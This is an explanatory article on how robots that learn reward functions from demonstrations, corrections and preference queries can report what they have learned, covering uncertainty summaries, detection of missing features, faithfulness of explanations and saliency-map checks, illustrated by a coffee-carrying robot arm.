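# How a learning robot can explain to its user what it has learned

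## What a learning robot knows and what its user cannot see

Some robots learn a task from their user. The user shows the robot a movement, pushes it when it goes wrong or answers its questions, and software turns these signals into an estimate of what the user wants. Research on explaining robot learning studies how the robot can report that estimate back in a form the user can understand and check. It draws on robot learning, human-robot interaction and explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make learned models intelligible to people. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) notes that the learning process is often a black box to the user, who in the worst case cannot predict the robot's behaviour until after deployment and long testing.

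Suppose a user teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table, past an open laptop and the person sitting behind it. She guides the arm several times, and it learns to take a wide curve around both. A week later, someone has moved the laptop to the other end of the table, and the arm carries the cup past it, only ten centimetres away. The arm is working properly and doing what it learned, but the user could not see what that was. The example adapts a task from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a study of robots that learn when people push them.

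### How the arm learns

A *trajectory* is one complete movement of the arm. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour that may matter to the task, such as the length of the path or the smallest distance between cup and laptop. A *reward function* is a rule that scores trajectories. In the simplest case, it multiplies the value of each feature by a number called its *weight* and adds up the results. The weight determines how much a feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the score. In symbols, R = w · φ, where φ is the list of feature values and w the list of weights. The designer usually supplies the features, so the robot only has to learn the weights. The arm then plans the trajectory with the highest score.

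In this example, the user's weights are 1.5 for distance from the laptop, 0.5 for distance from the person and −1 for path length. The arm has learned weights of 0, 2 and −1, in the same order. The numbers below are invented, and distances are in metres.

| Layout and path | From laptop | From person | Length | Score by user's weights | Score by arm's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching layout, direct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
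| Teaching layout, detour | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| New layout, beside the laptop | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| New layout, down the middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

When the person sits right behind the laptop, both sets of weights favour the detour by the same margin of 0.4. When the laptop is at the other end, the user would choose the middle path, but the arm chooses the one beside the laptop.

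How the arm arrives at such weights depends on its model of the teacher. People steer clumsily and answer carelessly, so the software cannot assume that every action shows what they want. The usual model treats the teacher as *noisily rational*, meaning that she tends to choose what scores well by her own reward function but sometimes makes mistakes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of a choice as proportional to exp(β · R), where R is its reward. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best. With β = 5 and the margin of 0.4 from the table, a user choosing between the two teaching paths takes the detour with a probability of about 0.88.

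The robot learns by running this model backwards. It holds a *belief*, a probability distribution over the reward functions the user might have in mind, and uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the weights under which the observed choice was likely. For the cup, the choice does not help the robot distinguish between the two sets of weights, because both give the detour a probability of 0.88. More teaching in the same layout does not help either, because every path there keeps the cup 20 centimetres further from the person than from the laptop. The two scores therefore differ by 0.3 on every path, and a constant difference does not affect the probabilities. If the software began with a mild default in favour of protecting people, that default determines which weights the robot favours. Distance from the laptop is then an *underspecified feature*, one that matters to the user but about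 which the teaching so far provides little information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward.

The kind of teaching also matters. Jeon and colleagues treat each kind as a choice from a set of options. In a *demonstration*, the user supplies a trajectory to show how the task should go. The options are all the trajectories she could have shown, so a single example rules out many weights at once. In a *preference query*, the robot shows two or more trajectories and asks which the user prefers. The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, and some questions are ones a person can't usefully answer. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey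 and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. They prove that the efficient order is to start with demonstrations, which give a coarse picture, and then settle the details with queries. In the cup example, if the arm showed both paths in the new layout and the user picked the middle one, that single answer would make her true weights about seventeen times more probable relative to the arm's, again with β = 5.

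A user can correct the robot physically by pushing the arm as it moves. The method of Losey and colleagues bends the planned trajectory in the direction of the push, compares the features of the two trajectories, and changes each feature's weight in proportion to the difference. In one simulation the arm learned to steer around a laptop after four corrections. But a push can also change weights that the user did not mean to change. A simulated person who wanted the cup carried lower kept accidentally pulling it towards her body, and had to correct the arm during 5.24 timesteps on average. When the researchers let each push change only the weight of the feature it had altered most, the average fell to 3.56. At the coffee table, this restriction could make the robot learn the wrong thing. If a push moved the cup slightly further from the person than from the laptop, only the weight for distance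 from the person would change, even if the user had pushed because of the laptop.

Ten people then taught a real arm three household tasks, one of which involved a laptop. They spent less effort and time than with an arm that only yielded to their pushes. But each task had only one unknown weight, so the confusion between laptop and person could not have arisen.

The coefficient β is itself an estimate. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting it too high is especially harmful. The robot then mistakes the user's accidental movements for signs of what the user wants.

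### The learning gap and the understanding gap

Two things have gone wrong in the coffee table example. The *learning gap* is the difference between what the user wants and what the robot has inferred. She cares about the laptop, but the arm gives it a weight of zero. The *understanding gap* is the difference between what the robot has inferred and what the user thinks it has inferred. She watched the arm avoid the laptop every time and concluded that it had learned to protect laptops.

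Either gap can exist alone, but the accident happens only when both are present. If the arm has the right weights but the user doubts it, the user will keep teaching it for no benefit. A user who knows that the weights are wrong can move the laptop and demonstrate again, or keep the cup away from the desk.

Watching a robot succeed under ordinary conditions reveals little about what it has learned. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, points out that watching an autonomous car on a mostly empty road tells an observer little about its driving style, because cars with quite different styles behave alike there. Likewise, a robot arm's success in the layout where it was taught tells its user little. A robot's manner can also mislead. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching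 robots. In three of them, scripted behaviour, gaze or responsiveness made a robot appear to learn when it was not learning, and teachers exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing for a robot that would never use these changes. The 20 papers came from one reference list, so we cannot tell from them how common this is, but they do show that a teacher's impression of progress is poor evidence that a robot is learning.

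An explanation directly affects only the understanding gap. For example, a screen beside the arm might list distance from the person as very important and distance from the laptop as irrelevant. Reading it changes the user's view of the arm but none of the arm's weights. The learning gap narrows only if she recognises that the laptop entry is wrong and then teaches the arm something relevant to it. Repeating the original demonstration would not help, for the reason shown in the table.

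*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used simulations to test separately how a learner's feedback affects the teacher's estimate of the learner and how it affects the teaching. Simulated teachers taught a learner to sort 50 objects into three bins, and in some runs the learner indicated before each example which bin it expected. Without this signal the teachers significantly overestimated what the learner could do, and with it they tracked its performance accurately in most conditions. The teaching improved in only one condition, where the learner's only problem was a bad prior belief. Where the learner lacked a feature that the task required, no choice of examples could help, but the signal let the teacher notice that progress had ended and stop. The most capable simulated teacher always had the true learner among the possibilities it considered,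 an advantage that people may lack.

The same researchers ran an online study with 87 participants and a smaller one with a physical robot, and found that feedback can improve real teachers' estimates too. The physical robot signalled by glancing towards the expected bin, which worked better when participants knew what to expect. Some of those who didn't know thought the glance was a simple acknowledgement.

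When people and robots work on both gaps together, one may close faster than the other. Yuan and colleagues (2022) built a scouting game in which a group of robots inferred the user's priorities from feedback while explaining their own decisions. BIGAI, the institute behind the work, reports in *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023) that the robots matched the user's values as early as a quarter of the way into the game, while users had an accurate picture of the robots' values only about halfway through. In between, a user may keep correcting something the robots already have right.

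### Explaining an action, a policy or an objective

A user who asks "Why did it do that?" may want different kinds of explanation. An explanation of a single *action* accounts for one choice in one situation. For example, the arm passed beside the laptop because that path kept it furthest from the person. This explanation may be correct and still not help the user predict what the arm will do in another situation.

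A *policy* is the complete mapping from situations to actions. Nobody can list the whole mapping for a household, so an explanation has to select from it. One method in Huang's thesis shows users a policy's critical states, the situations in which the policy rates one action much higher than the others, so that they can decide when to take over. For the arm, a critical state might be the point where the path forks between laptop and person.

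An explanation of the inferred *objective* reports the reward function, meaning which features count, how much, and in which direction. It applies to tables the arm has never seen, and the user needs it to compare the arm's aims with her own. But even a correct list of weights does not show her that the camera mistakes the laptop for a placemat or that the planner misses the best path. In imitation learning, as Habibian and colleagues explain, the robot copies the teacher's mapping from states to actions and infers no reward function, so an account of its "objective" would be a reconstruction by whoever wrote the explanation.

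### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can fail without the user noticing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing software, separates two properties that evaluations often confuse. A robot's explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what determines the robot's behaviour, and *plausible* if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

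The cup example shows how each can occur without the other. In the teaching layout, the arm takes its detour and the screen shows "Keeping clear of the laptop, because liquid damages electronics." The user accepts this explanation because it fits the movement she has just seen and is the reason she would have given. But it is false, since the laptop's weight is zero and the arm would have made the same detour around an empty patch of table in front of that person. If the screen instead showed "Distance from laptop: weight 0," the explanation would be faithful, but the user has seen the arm avoid the laptop twenty times and might well take the line for a software fault.

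The user cannot tell which message to trust by judgement alone. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by inspecting it, because someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Asking users whether an explanation makes sense therefore measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. A *counterfactual*, a changed version of the situation, gives better evidence. For example, the user can move the laptop away from the person and see whether the arm still avoids it. Faithfulness also serves the user's interest. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that the recipient of an explanation wants to understand how the decision came about, which is a different aim from being persuaded that it was right.

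Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect a search to find counterexamples to nearly any method, and they propose asking how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs. "Stays away from people" might describe the arm well on an open table but badly in a narrow kitchen, where path length starts to outweigh distance from people.

When a robot learns a linear reward, an engineer can check whether an explanation is faithful by comparing what the screen shows with the weights stored in the machine. Large neural networks have no comparable record. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess the faithfulness of these networks' explanations through indirect proxies, and the results can vary with the task and the model. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), training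 on human text makes a language model's explanations of itself plausible by default. This is relevant to vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction into robot movements, when they also write out reasons.

### From extraction to testing

An explanation for the coffee arm starts with extracting what the arm has inferred and how certain it is. A summary of the arm's belief would have marked the laptop's weight as a guess. The explanation must then present this in a form the user can take in, such as a short list, an example movement, a question or a sentence. Next, the user checks it against her own wishes. She can use a *verification test*, a question or situation whose outcome shows whether the learned reward function agrees with hers, such as the table with the laptop at its far end. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) develops efficient tests of this kind. Its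 biggest assumption, by its own account, is that the reward is a linear combination of features that the human and robot share. If the check fails, the user corrects the arm, and the summary on the screen is out of date until the software extracts it again.

The tool needs its own test, with people who did not design it. One group of users sees the explanation and another does not, and both predict where the arm will carry the cup on a table that neither group has seen.

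## Working out what the robot is sure of and what it is guessing

When a robot learns a weighted sum of named features, its belief is a set of stored numbers that software can read. Deciding which numbers to report is hard, because the belief covers many possible weightings and a user can take in only a few figures. If the report leaves out the wrong ones, a guess will look like something the robot is sure of.

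### One answer, worked through

Suppose a robot arm carrying a cup scores each movement from 0 to 1 on two features: closeness to the table and clearance from a laptop. It shows the user two trajectories. Trajectory A stays low but passes near the laptop, and scores 1.0 on closeness and 0.2 on clearance. Trajectory B travels higher and further from the laptop, and scores 0.4 on closeness and 0.8 on clearance. The arm starts with three equally likely weightings: only the table matters, only the laptop matters, or both matter equally. The user then picks B.

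The noisily rational model gives the probability of that pick under each weighting. With β = 1, it is exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)), where R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two trajectories.

| Weighting (table, laptop) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability of picking B | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), table only | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| (0, 1), laptop only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
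| (0.7, 0.7), both | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Because the three weightings started equal, Bayes' rule only has to divide each probability by their total, 1.5, to get the last column.

Reporting the probability that each feature matters is more informative than reporting only the most probable weighting. In the arm's current belief, laptop clearance matters with a probability of 76% and closeness to the table with a probability of 57%. Both figures were 67% before the question, so the answer moved each by about ten percentage points. It supplied roughly 0.04 bits of information out of a possible one. The most probable single weighting is that only laptop clearance matters, but its probability is just 43%, and reporting it alone would leave out closeness to the table, which probably matters.

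These percentages also depend on β. With β = 5, which assumes a more reliable user, the same answer would give "laptop only" 64% and "table only" 3%. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of the human can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also identifies conditions under which the reward error grows only in proportion to the model error.

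An engineer can test the reported confidence without knowing the user's true weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) measures how well the learned belief predicts the user's answers to a separate, randomly generated set of questions. If the arm asked about A and B again, the predicted probability that the user would choose B would be 0.53 with β = 1 and 0.77 with β = 5. A run of further answers would show which prediction is more accurate.

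### Why behaviour is easier to report than weights

A screen could list the weights, but their size depends on the units of the features. In the coffee-table example, the user's weight for distance from the laptop was 1.5 and her weight for distance from the person was 0.5, with both distances in metres. If an engineer changes the laptop distance to centimetres, its weight has to become 0.015 for the arm to move as before, and a user reading the list could then think that the laptop hardly matters.

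A feature's range causes the same problem. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, works through a model of wages in a 1985 survey of 534 people. The raw coefficients make union membership look like the most important factor, at −0.117 for non-members against 0.035 for a year of experience, because membership is either 0 or 1 while experience varies by decades. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation makes them comparable. With the survey's figures, this gives about 0.43 for experience and less than 0.05 for union membership.

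The same correction works for a robot, but someone has to choose the trajectories over which to measure the standard deviation. If every path in the sample stays about a metre from the laptop, that distance barely varies and its corrected weight falls almost to zero, even though the distance could still determine the best path on a crowded table.

The overall size of the weights is also ambiguous. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that multiplying all the weights by a constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Weights of (0, 5) with β = 1 are equivalent to weights of (0, 1) with β = 5. A large weight can therefore mean that a feature matters a lot or only that the user answers consistently. Bobu and colleagues remove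 the ambiguity by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1. The three weightings above also have a length of about 1.

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, avoid listing weights at all and summarise what the robot would do. For each weighting θ, the software finds the best trajectory ξ_θ and measures its features f(ξ_θ). It then takes the mean and the standard deviation of those features across the belief:

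μ = E[f(ξ_θ)], σ = SD[f(ξ_θ)]

This gives two numbers per feature, a mean and a spread, however complicated the belief is. In the researchers' example, a robot puts away dishes. Stacking distance has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0, while carrying height has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. The robot would stack the dishes in the right place under every weighting it still considers possible, but it is unsure how high to carry them. The researchers then choose questions that reveal this summary to the user.

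For the cup, suppose the arm's planner can also produce a trajectory C, which scores 0.8 on closeness and 0.7 on clearance. "Table only" leads to A, "laptop only" to B and "both" to C. Mean closeness is then 0.24 × 1.0 + 0.43 × 0.4 + 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.68, and mean clearance is about 0.62. The spreads are 0.25 and 0.24, both wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The cup will probably travel fairly low and fairly clear of the laptop, but the arm is still unsure of both. With real measurements, the screen could give both figures in centimetres, which, unlike weights, a user can picture and check with a ruler.

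When a robot reports how it would behave, it also leaves out doubts that don't affect its behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) note in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that many parameter settings can give the same reward, and many rewards can lead to the same behaviour. A robot may therefore be very unsure of its parameters and still know exactly what to do.

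The robot may know what to do only in the layout where it learned. In the teaching layout of the coffee-table example, the user's weights and the arm's weights lead to the same detour. If the arm's belief were split evenly between the two, its summary there would give a mean distance of 40 centimetres from the laptop and a spread of zero. With the laptop at the far end, the two sets of weights lead to different paths, so the mean falls to 25 centimetres and the spread rises to 15. The summary should therefore cover the layouts the robot is likely to encounter.

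Simulations in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) support this caution. The study generated 40 simulated users and 200 estimates of each user's weights, then tested the estimates in new scenarios. Almost perfect estimates always produced the best path. The performance of less accurate estimates varied widely, so a fairly small error in the weights did not guarantee good behaviour in a new scenario.

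Averages can also mislead when the robot's belief is split between two options. If half the belief favours passing to the left of a person and half to the right, the mean position is where the person is standing. The large spread shows that the robot is uncertain, but the robot would never choose the mean path. In such a case, a report should describe the two likely paths separately.

### When none of the features fits

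So far, the arm has measured what the user cared about. Now suppose software with a fixed β starts again from equal beliefs, and she demonstrates a trajectory D that keeps the cup away from her body, a distance the arm does not measure. D scores 0.3 on closeness and 0.3 on clearance, so it is a poor choice under all three weightings. The software must still divide its belief among them. With β = 5, it assigns 51% to "laptop only", although the demonstration had nothing to do with the laptop.

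The error arises because the calculation only compares the weightings with one another, so if they all fit badly, the least bad one still gets the highest probability. Bobu and colleagues treat β as a second unknown, which they call situational confidence. Their software keeps a joint probability distribution over the weightings and β, and updates it with every input. The table gives the probability that a user would demonstrate D, out of the four trajectories, for three values of β.

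| Weighting | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Laptop only | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Someone choosing at random would demonstrate D with a probability of 0.25. D becomes less likely as β rises under every weighting the software considers, so the best available explanation is that the user is acting almost at random. If all nine combinations of weighting and β start out equally likely, the weightings end up at 32%, 36% and 32%, close to the one third each started with. If she had demonstrated C, its probability under "both" would have risen with β from 0.26 to 0.57, and the software would have assigned more probability to that weighting and to a high β.

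The robot should therefore report that it does not understand the input if the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every weighting. It should not report this merely because the weightings are almost equally likely. That can happen after the user has answered only one question, even if one weighting fits her answer well, and more questions would distinguish the weightings. But when every weighting fits badly, more questions about the same features will not reveal the missing feature.

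The researchers tested the method on demonstrations from 12 people, who guided a seven-jointed arm carrying a coffee cup from a cupboard shelf to the table, past a laptop. The software measured efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the task was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the correct weighting. The other two came too close to the laptop, and when all 12 were combined, the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. When the task was to keep the cup away from the participant's body, which the software did not measure, the belief was spread evenly over the weightings and concentrated at the lowest values of β.

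A third task shows that a low β does not always mean a missing feature. Participants had to keep the cup close to the table, and the software measured this by adding up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path. By this measure, the best movement drops the cup to the table at once and then moves it along the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, so single demonstrations looked noisy and did not clearly favor one weighting, though all 12 together identified the correct one. The arm had the right feature, but its definition did not match what people meant by "close to the table".

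### Detecting an unexplained push

Updating the full joint belief takes too long while a person is pushing a moving arm. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, had already developed a faster test for this case, based on wasted effort. A push straight down is the easiest way to bring a cup closer to the table. A mostly sideways push may lower the cup a little too, but a user who only wanted it lower would not have pushed that way. The software therefore calculates the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the real one:

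β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent push, and k is the number of dimensions in which the arm can receive a push, seven if each joint counts as one. For example, if the squared effort of the push was 10 in made-up units, β̂ is 3.5 when 9 would have been enough and about 0.44 when 2 would have been enough. The software compares β̂ with values from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, and estimates the probability that a known feature explains the new push. The lower this probability, the less the weights change, and at zero they do not change.

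For the first test, 12 people each pushed the arm to correct it while it carried a cup. The arm did not learn from these pushes. The researchers asked people to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They then ran the calculation several times on the recorded pushes, varying which features the software included. β̂ was significantly higher when the software included the feature the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017). When it didn't, β̂ was near zero, but the pushes still noticeably changed the features that were included, so ordinary software would have learned something false from them.

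In a second study, 12 participants corrected an arm that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle, and the robot lacked the relevant feature in half of the tasks. Each person used both the new method and a version that treated every push as reliable. The new method brought the final behaviour significantly closer to the intended behaviour when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but the study found no significant difference when the robot had the feature. Participants also reported less need to undo unwanted changes with the new method.

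These results are good evidence that the test protects the robot from false lessons, at least for one arm and a handful of features. They provide little evidence about whether it informs the user, because the robot never told participants that it had failed to understand them and just learned less. Participants' ratings of how well it understood what they wanted did not differ significantly between the two versions. The 2020 paper suggests that a robot working jointly with a person should stop and ask for clarification, while for a robot carrying out a task near someone, discarding a correction it can't explain may be appropriate. But without a message, the user can't tell whether the robot has discarded her correction, is slow to learn, or is broken.

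### How far to trust the fit test

A good fit does not prove that the robot has all the features it needs. With a rich enough set of possible rewards, some weighting will explain almost any single input, and the software will treat any remaining mismatch as small user errors. A known feature may also vary with the missing one. Bobu and colleagues call this confusion perhaps the biggest limitation of their method, and they expect only many varied inputs to reveal it.

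A poor fit can also have several causes. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. When the features are at fault, *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço and Bobu, 2023) separates a feature that is missing from one that the robot has learned badly and that fails in new surroundings. A robot that treats both as missing keeps adding features and may pick up accidental patterns. The message on the screen should therefore say that the input does not fit, without giving a reason.

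The screen also should not show β as a percentage, because its absolute size has no universal meaning. An engineer has to calibrate the threshold, for example on a few simulated trajectories. For pushes, the engineer uses recordings of real people, and the researchers could not yet automate this calibration.

A robot's admission that it is unsure is most useful when the user can act on it. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robot whose β̂ falls below the threshold asks the person to teach it a new feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) had introduced a way to do this, in which the person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, she would start above it and move the arm away. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the option of moving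 the object while keeping the robot's motion the same, so that only the object can account for the difference. In shared control, where a robot assists a person who is steering it, the system in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) hands back control when none of its known intentions explains the person's input.

A different remedy suits features that the robot measures but the demonstrations leave ambiguous. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot detects such features statistically and asks for demonstrations that address them.

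### What the report has to contain

A usable report starts with the estimate, which is what the robot would do, in units the user can see. Next to it belongs the confidence, meaning how far that behaviour would vary across the belief, in which layouts, and how much teaching lies behind it. If the latest input fitted badly, the report has to admit it. It also has to list the features the robot considered. For the arm in the worked example, after the user has picked B and demonstrated D, the screen might read:

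"I measure only height above the table and distance from the laptop. The path you want is probably fairly low and fairly clear of the laptop, but I've had only one answer from you, so both guesses could still change. Your last demonstration doesn't fit either measurement. Does something else matter to you?"

The list of features is the user's only protection when the fit test misses a problem. If D had happened to keep well clear of the laptop, the arm would have found a good explanation for D and raised no flag, but the user could still have seen from the list that the arm does not measure the distance to her body.

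## Reading a learned reward that has no named features

A robot has no list of measured features that could protect the user when its reward function is a neural network that takes in camera images or raw joint positions. Nobody chooses the features; the network forms its own during training. RoboReward is a recent example. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes it as a model with eight billion parameters that takes a video of the robot and a verbal description of the task, and returns a score from 1 to 5.

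Many reward networks still end in a weighted sum, R = w · h, which has the same form as the coffee arm's R = w · φ. But h is a list of perhaps thousands of unnamed values that the network calculates from the image. An engineer can print w, but knowing that value 2,017 has a weight of 0.3 doesn't help a user.

The scores can be badly wrong. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that had to put an onion into a big pot but left it on the table and placed an egg on the pot instead. The correct score was 1, but two versions of RoboReward gave 4 and 5. The paper attributes such errors to a reliance on coarse cues about objects and actions. Watching a robot trained on such a reward may not show why it fails. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, point out that when a rollout fails, the robot may have learned the wrong reward, or it may have the right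 reward but not know how to achieve it.

### Marking the inputs that matter

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. One way to make one is to calculate how much the reward would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker (the gradient). Another is to blur one patch at a time and record how much the reward changes. Blurring works better when the relevant objects cover many pixels.

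Michaud and his co-authors used both methods on networks they had trained to reproduce known rewards. In one test, a software agent moved around a small grid and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The network received images from before and after each move. Applying the true rule requires both images, because the agent hides the block when standing on it. But the gradients were far larger in the later image, so the researchers guessed that the network had learned a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if not.

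They tested this guess, which the map had suggested, on images they made by hand, and the results confirmed it. When an image had no goal block, the network returned almost 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When an image had two goal blocks and the agent was on one of them, the network returned about 0 instead of the correct answer, 1.

The reward network for Seaquest, a submarine video game, also responded most consistently to the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network responded mostly to the ball. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier.

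These faults did less harm than the maps suggest. An agent trained on the faulty grid reward performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even on a grid with two goal blocks. There the network returned about 0 on a goal and slightly less everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best option. In Seaquest without the display, the agent trained on the noisy reward scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display, the scores were 712 and 1,746. The grid reward would still fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goal blocks, because the agent would head straight for it.

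A saliency map registers every change in the reward, including changes that don't affect behaviour. Suppose the coffee arm's network adds a bonus for each centimetre the cup moves towards the shelf and subtracts the same amount for each centimetre it moves away. Every path between the same two end points gets the same total bonus, so the bonus cannot affect which path the arm takes. The map would still highlight the shelf. A tiny change that swaps the ranking of the two best paths would barely show on the map, even though the arm would move differently. One remedy is to convert the reward into an equivalent one that is easier to read before drawing it. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this proposal to Jenner and Gleave.

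A bright patch on a map can also have more than one meaning. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, several models were trained on corrections to a robot's movement that were meant to teach them to take account of a laptop. All of them instead tied the feature to the area where the laptop and the cup had started. One model learned something close to the true feature, but only when the corrections moved the laptop itself. If a map lights up the laptop's corner of the table, the user can't tell whether the robot has learned about the laptop or about that area until someone moves the laptop.

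### Checking that the map depends on the network

A map can look convincing because it traces the outlines of objects, which any edge-detection filter can do without a trained network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple test for this. For the coffee arm, an engineer would make maps for a set of camera images, then replace the parameters of the network's last layer with random numbers and make the maps again. She would continue backwards, layer by layer, until no learned parameters remained. If the maps hardly change, they can't be explaining what the network learned.

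On image classifiers, plain gradients passed this *parameter-randomisation check*. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, failed it because its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the brightness of each pixel, and a bird in the picture remained recognisable in its maps even after many layers had been randomised, because the outline came from the photograph. But each map also marks whether a pixel raises or lowers the output. When the researchers took these signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately, a change that a person judging by eye would have missed.

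In a companion check, the engineer shuffles the training labels, trains a second network until it has memorised them, and compares the two networks' maps. For a reward learned from preference queries, she could shuffle the answers to those queries.

Whether a method passes the check depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built tasks with several objects in each picture, and Guided Backpropagation then passed. An engineer should therefore run the check on the robot's own camera images rather than rely on published results for photographs of birds. The check is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but practice is often looser in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers in that field typically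 make a few maps for one agent and interpret them by eye.

A map that passes shows only that the explanation depends on the network. The user still has to work out what the bright patch means. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods can miss faults and give engineers a false sense of security.

### Comparing two trajectories

A user may find it easier to compare movements than to interpret coloured pixels. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) shows a short piece of the robot's trajectory next to an alternative that starts in the same state, with the average reward the network gives each. The software produces the alternative by choosing actions, so the robot could always have followed it.

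The software searches for pairs that score well on six criteria. The last column gives the weights from the most informative of the 30 sets the researchers tried.

| Criterion | What the software looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward | 0.98 |
| Proximity | Similar positions and actions in both trajectories | 0.98 |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories | 0.85 |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and reward differences unlike those in earlier pairs | 0.58 |
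| State importance | A starting point where the robot strongly prefers some actions | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | An alternative with a high reward, as a trained robot would produce | 0.30 |

The simpler of the two search algorithms, Deviate and Continue, goes through every state of the original trajectory. From each one it makes three moves that depart from the original, then follows the robot's policy, with a 55% chance of stopping at each further step. The algorithm returns the pair with the best overall score.

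Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimisation searches more thoroughly. It treats each starting state as the root of a tree in which each branch is an action, with one extra branch that ends the trajectory. In each round, the algorithm picks a promising or little-explored branch, adds an action and completes the trajectory with random actions. It then scores the resulting pair and uses the score to update its estimates for the branches that led there. After ten rounds, it commits to the best action and starts again from the next state. It takes about 15 seconds per explanation, compared with 5 for the simpler algorithm.

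The researchers tested the explanations without human readers. They first learned a reward from 1,000 expert trajectories in a simulated burning building, where a player rescues people and fights the fire. A second neural network, standing in for the reader, was trained on 800 explanations and predicted the rewards of trajectories it had not seen. It did best with pairs from the tree search, significantly worse with Deviate and Continue, and much worse with random pairs. But the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards never exceeded 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most about 36% of the variation in those rewards.

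That result is weak evidence about people, because the stand-in could study hundreds of examples and received 46 hand-made measurements of each trajectory, such as the average distance from an object. A person looking at a camera-based robot has to find the relevant measurements herself. The criteria might also need different weights for people. Sparsity had little or even negative correlation with how much the stand-in learned, but it might matter more for people, who can compare only a few things at once.

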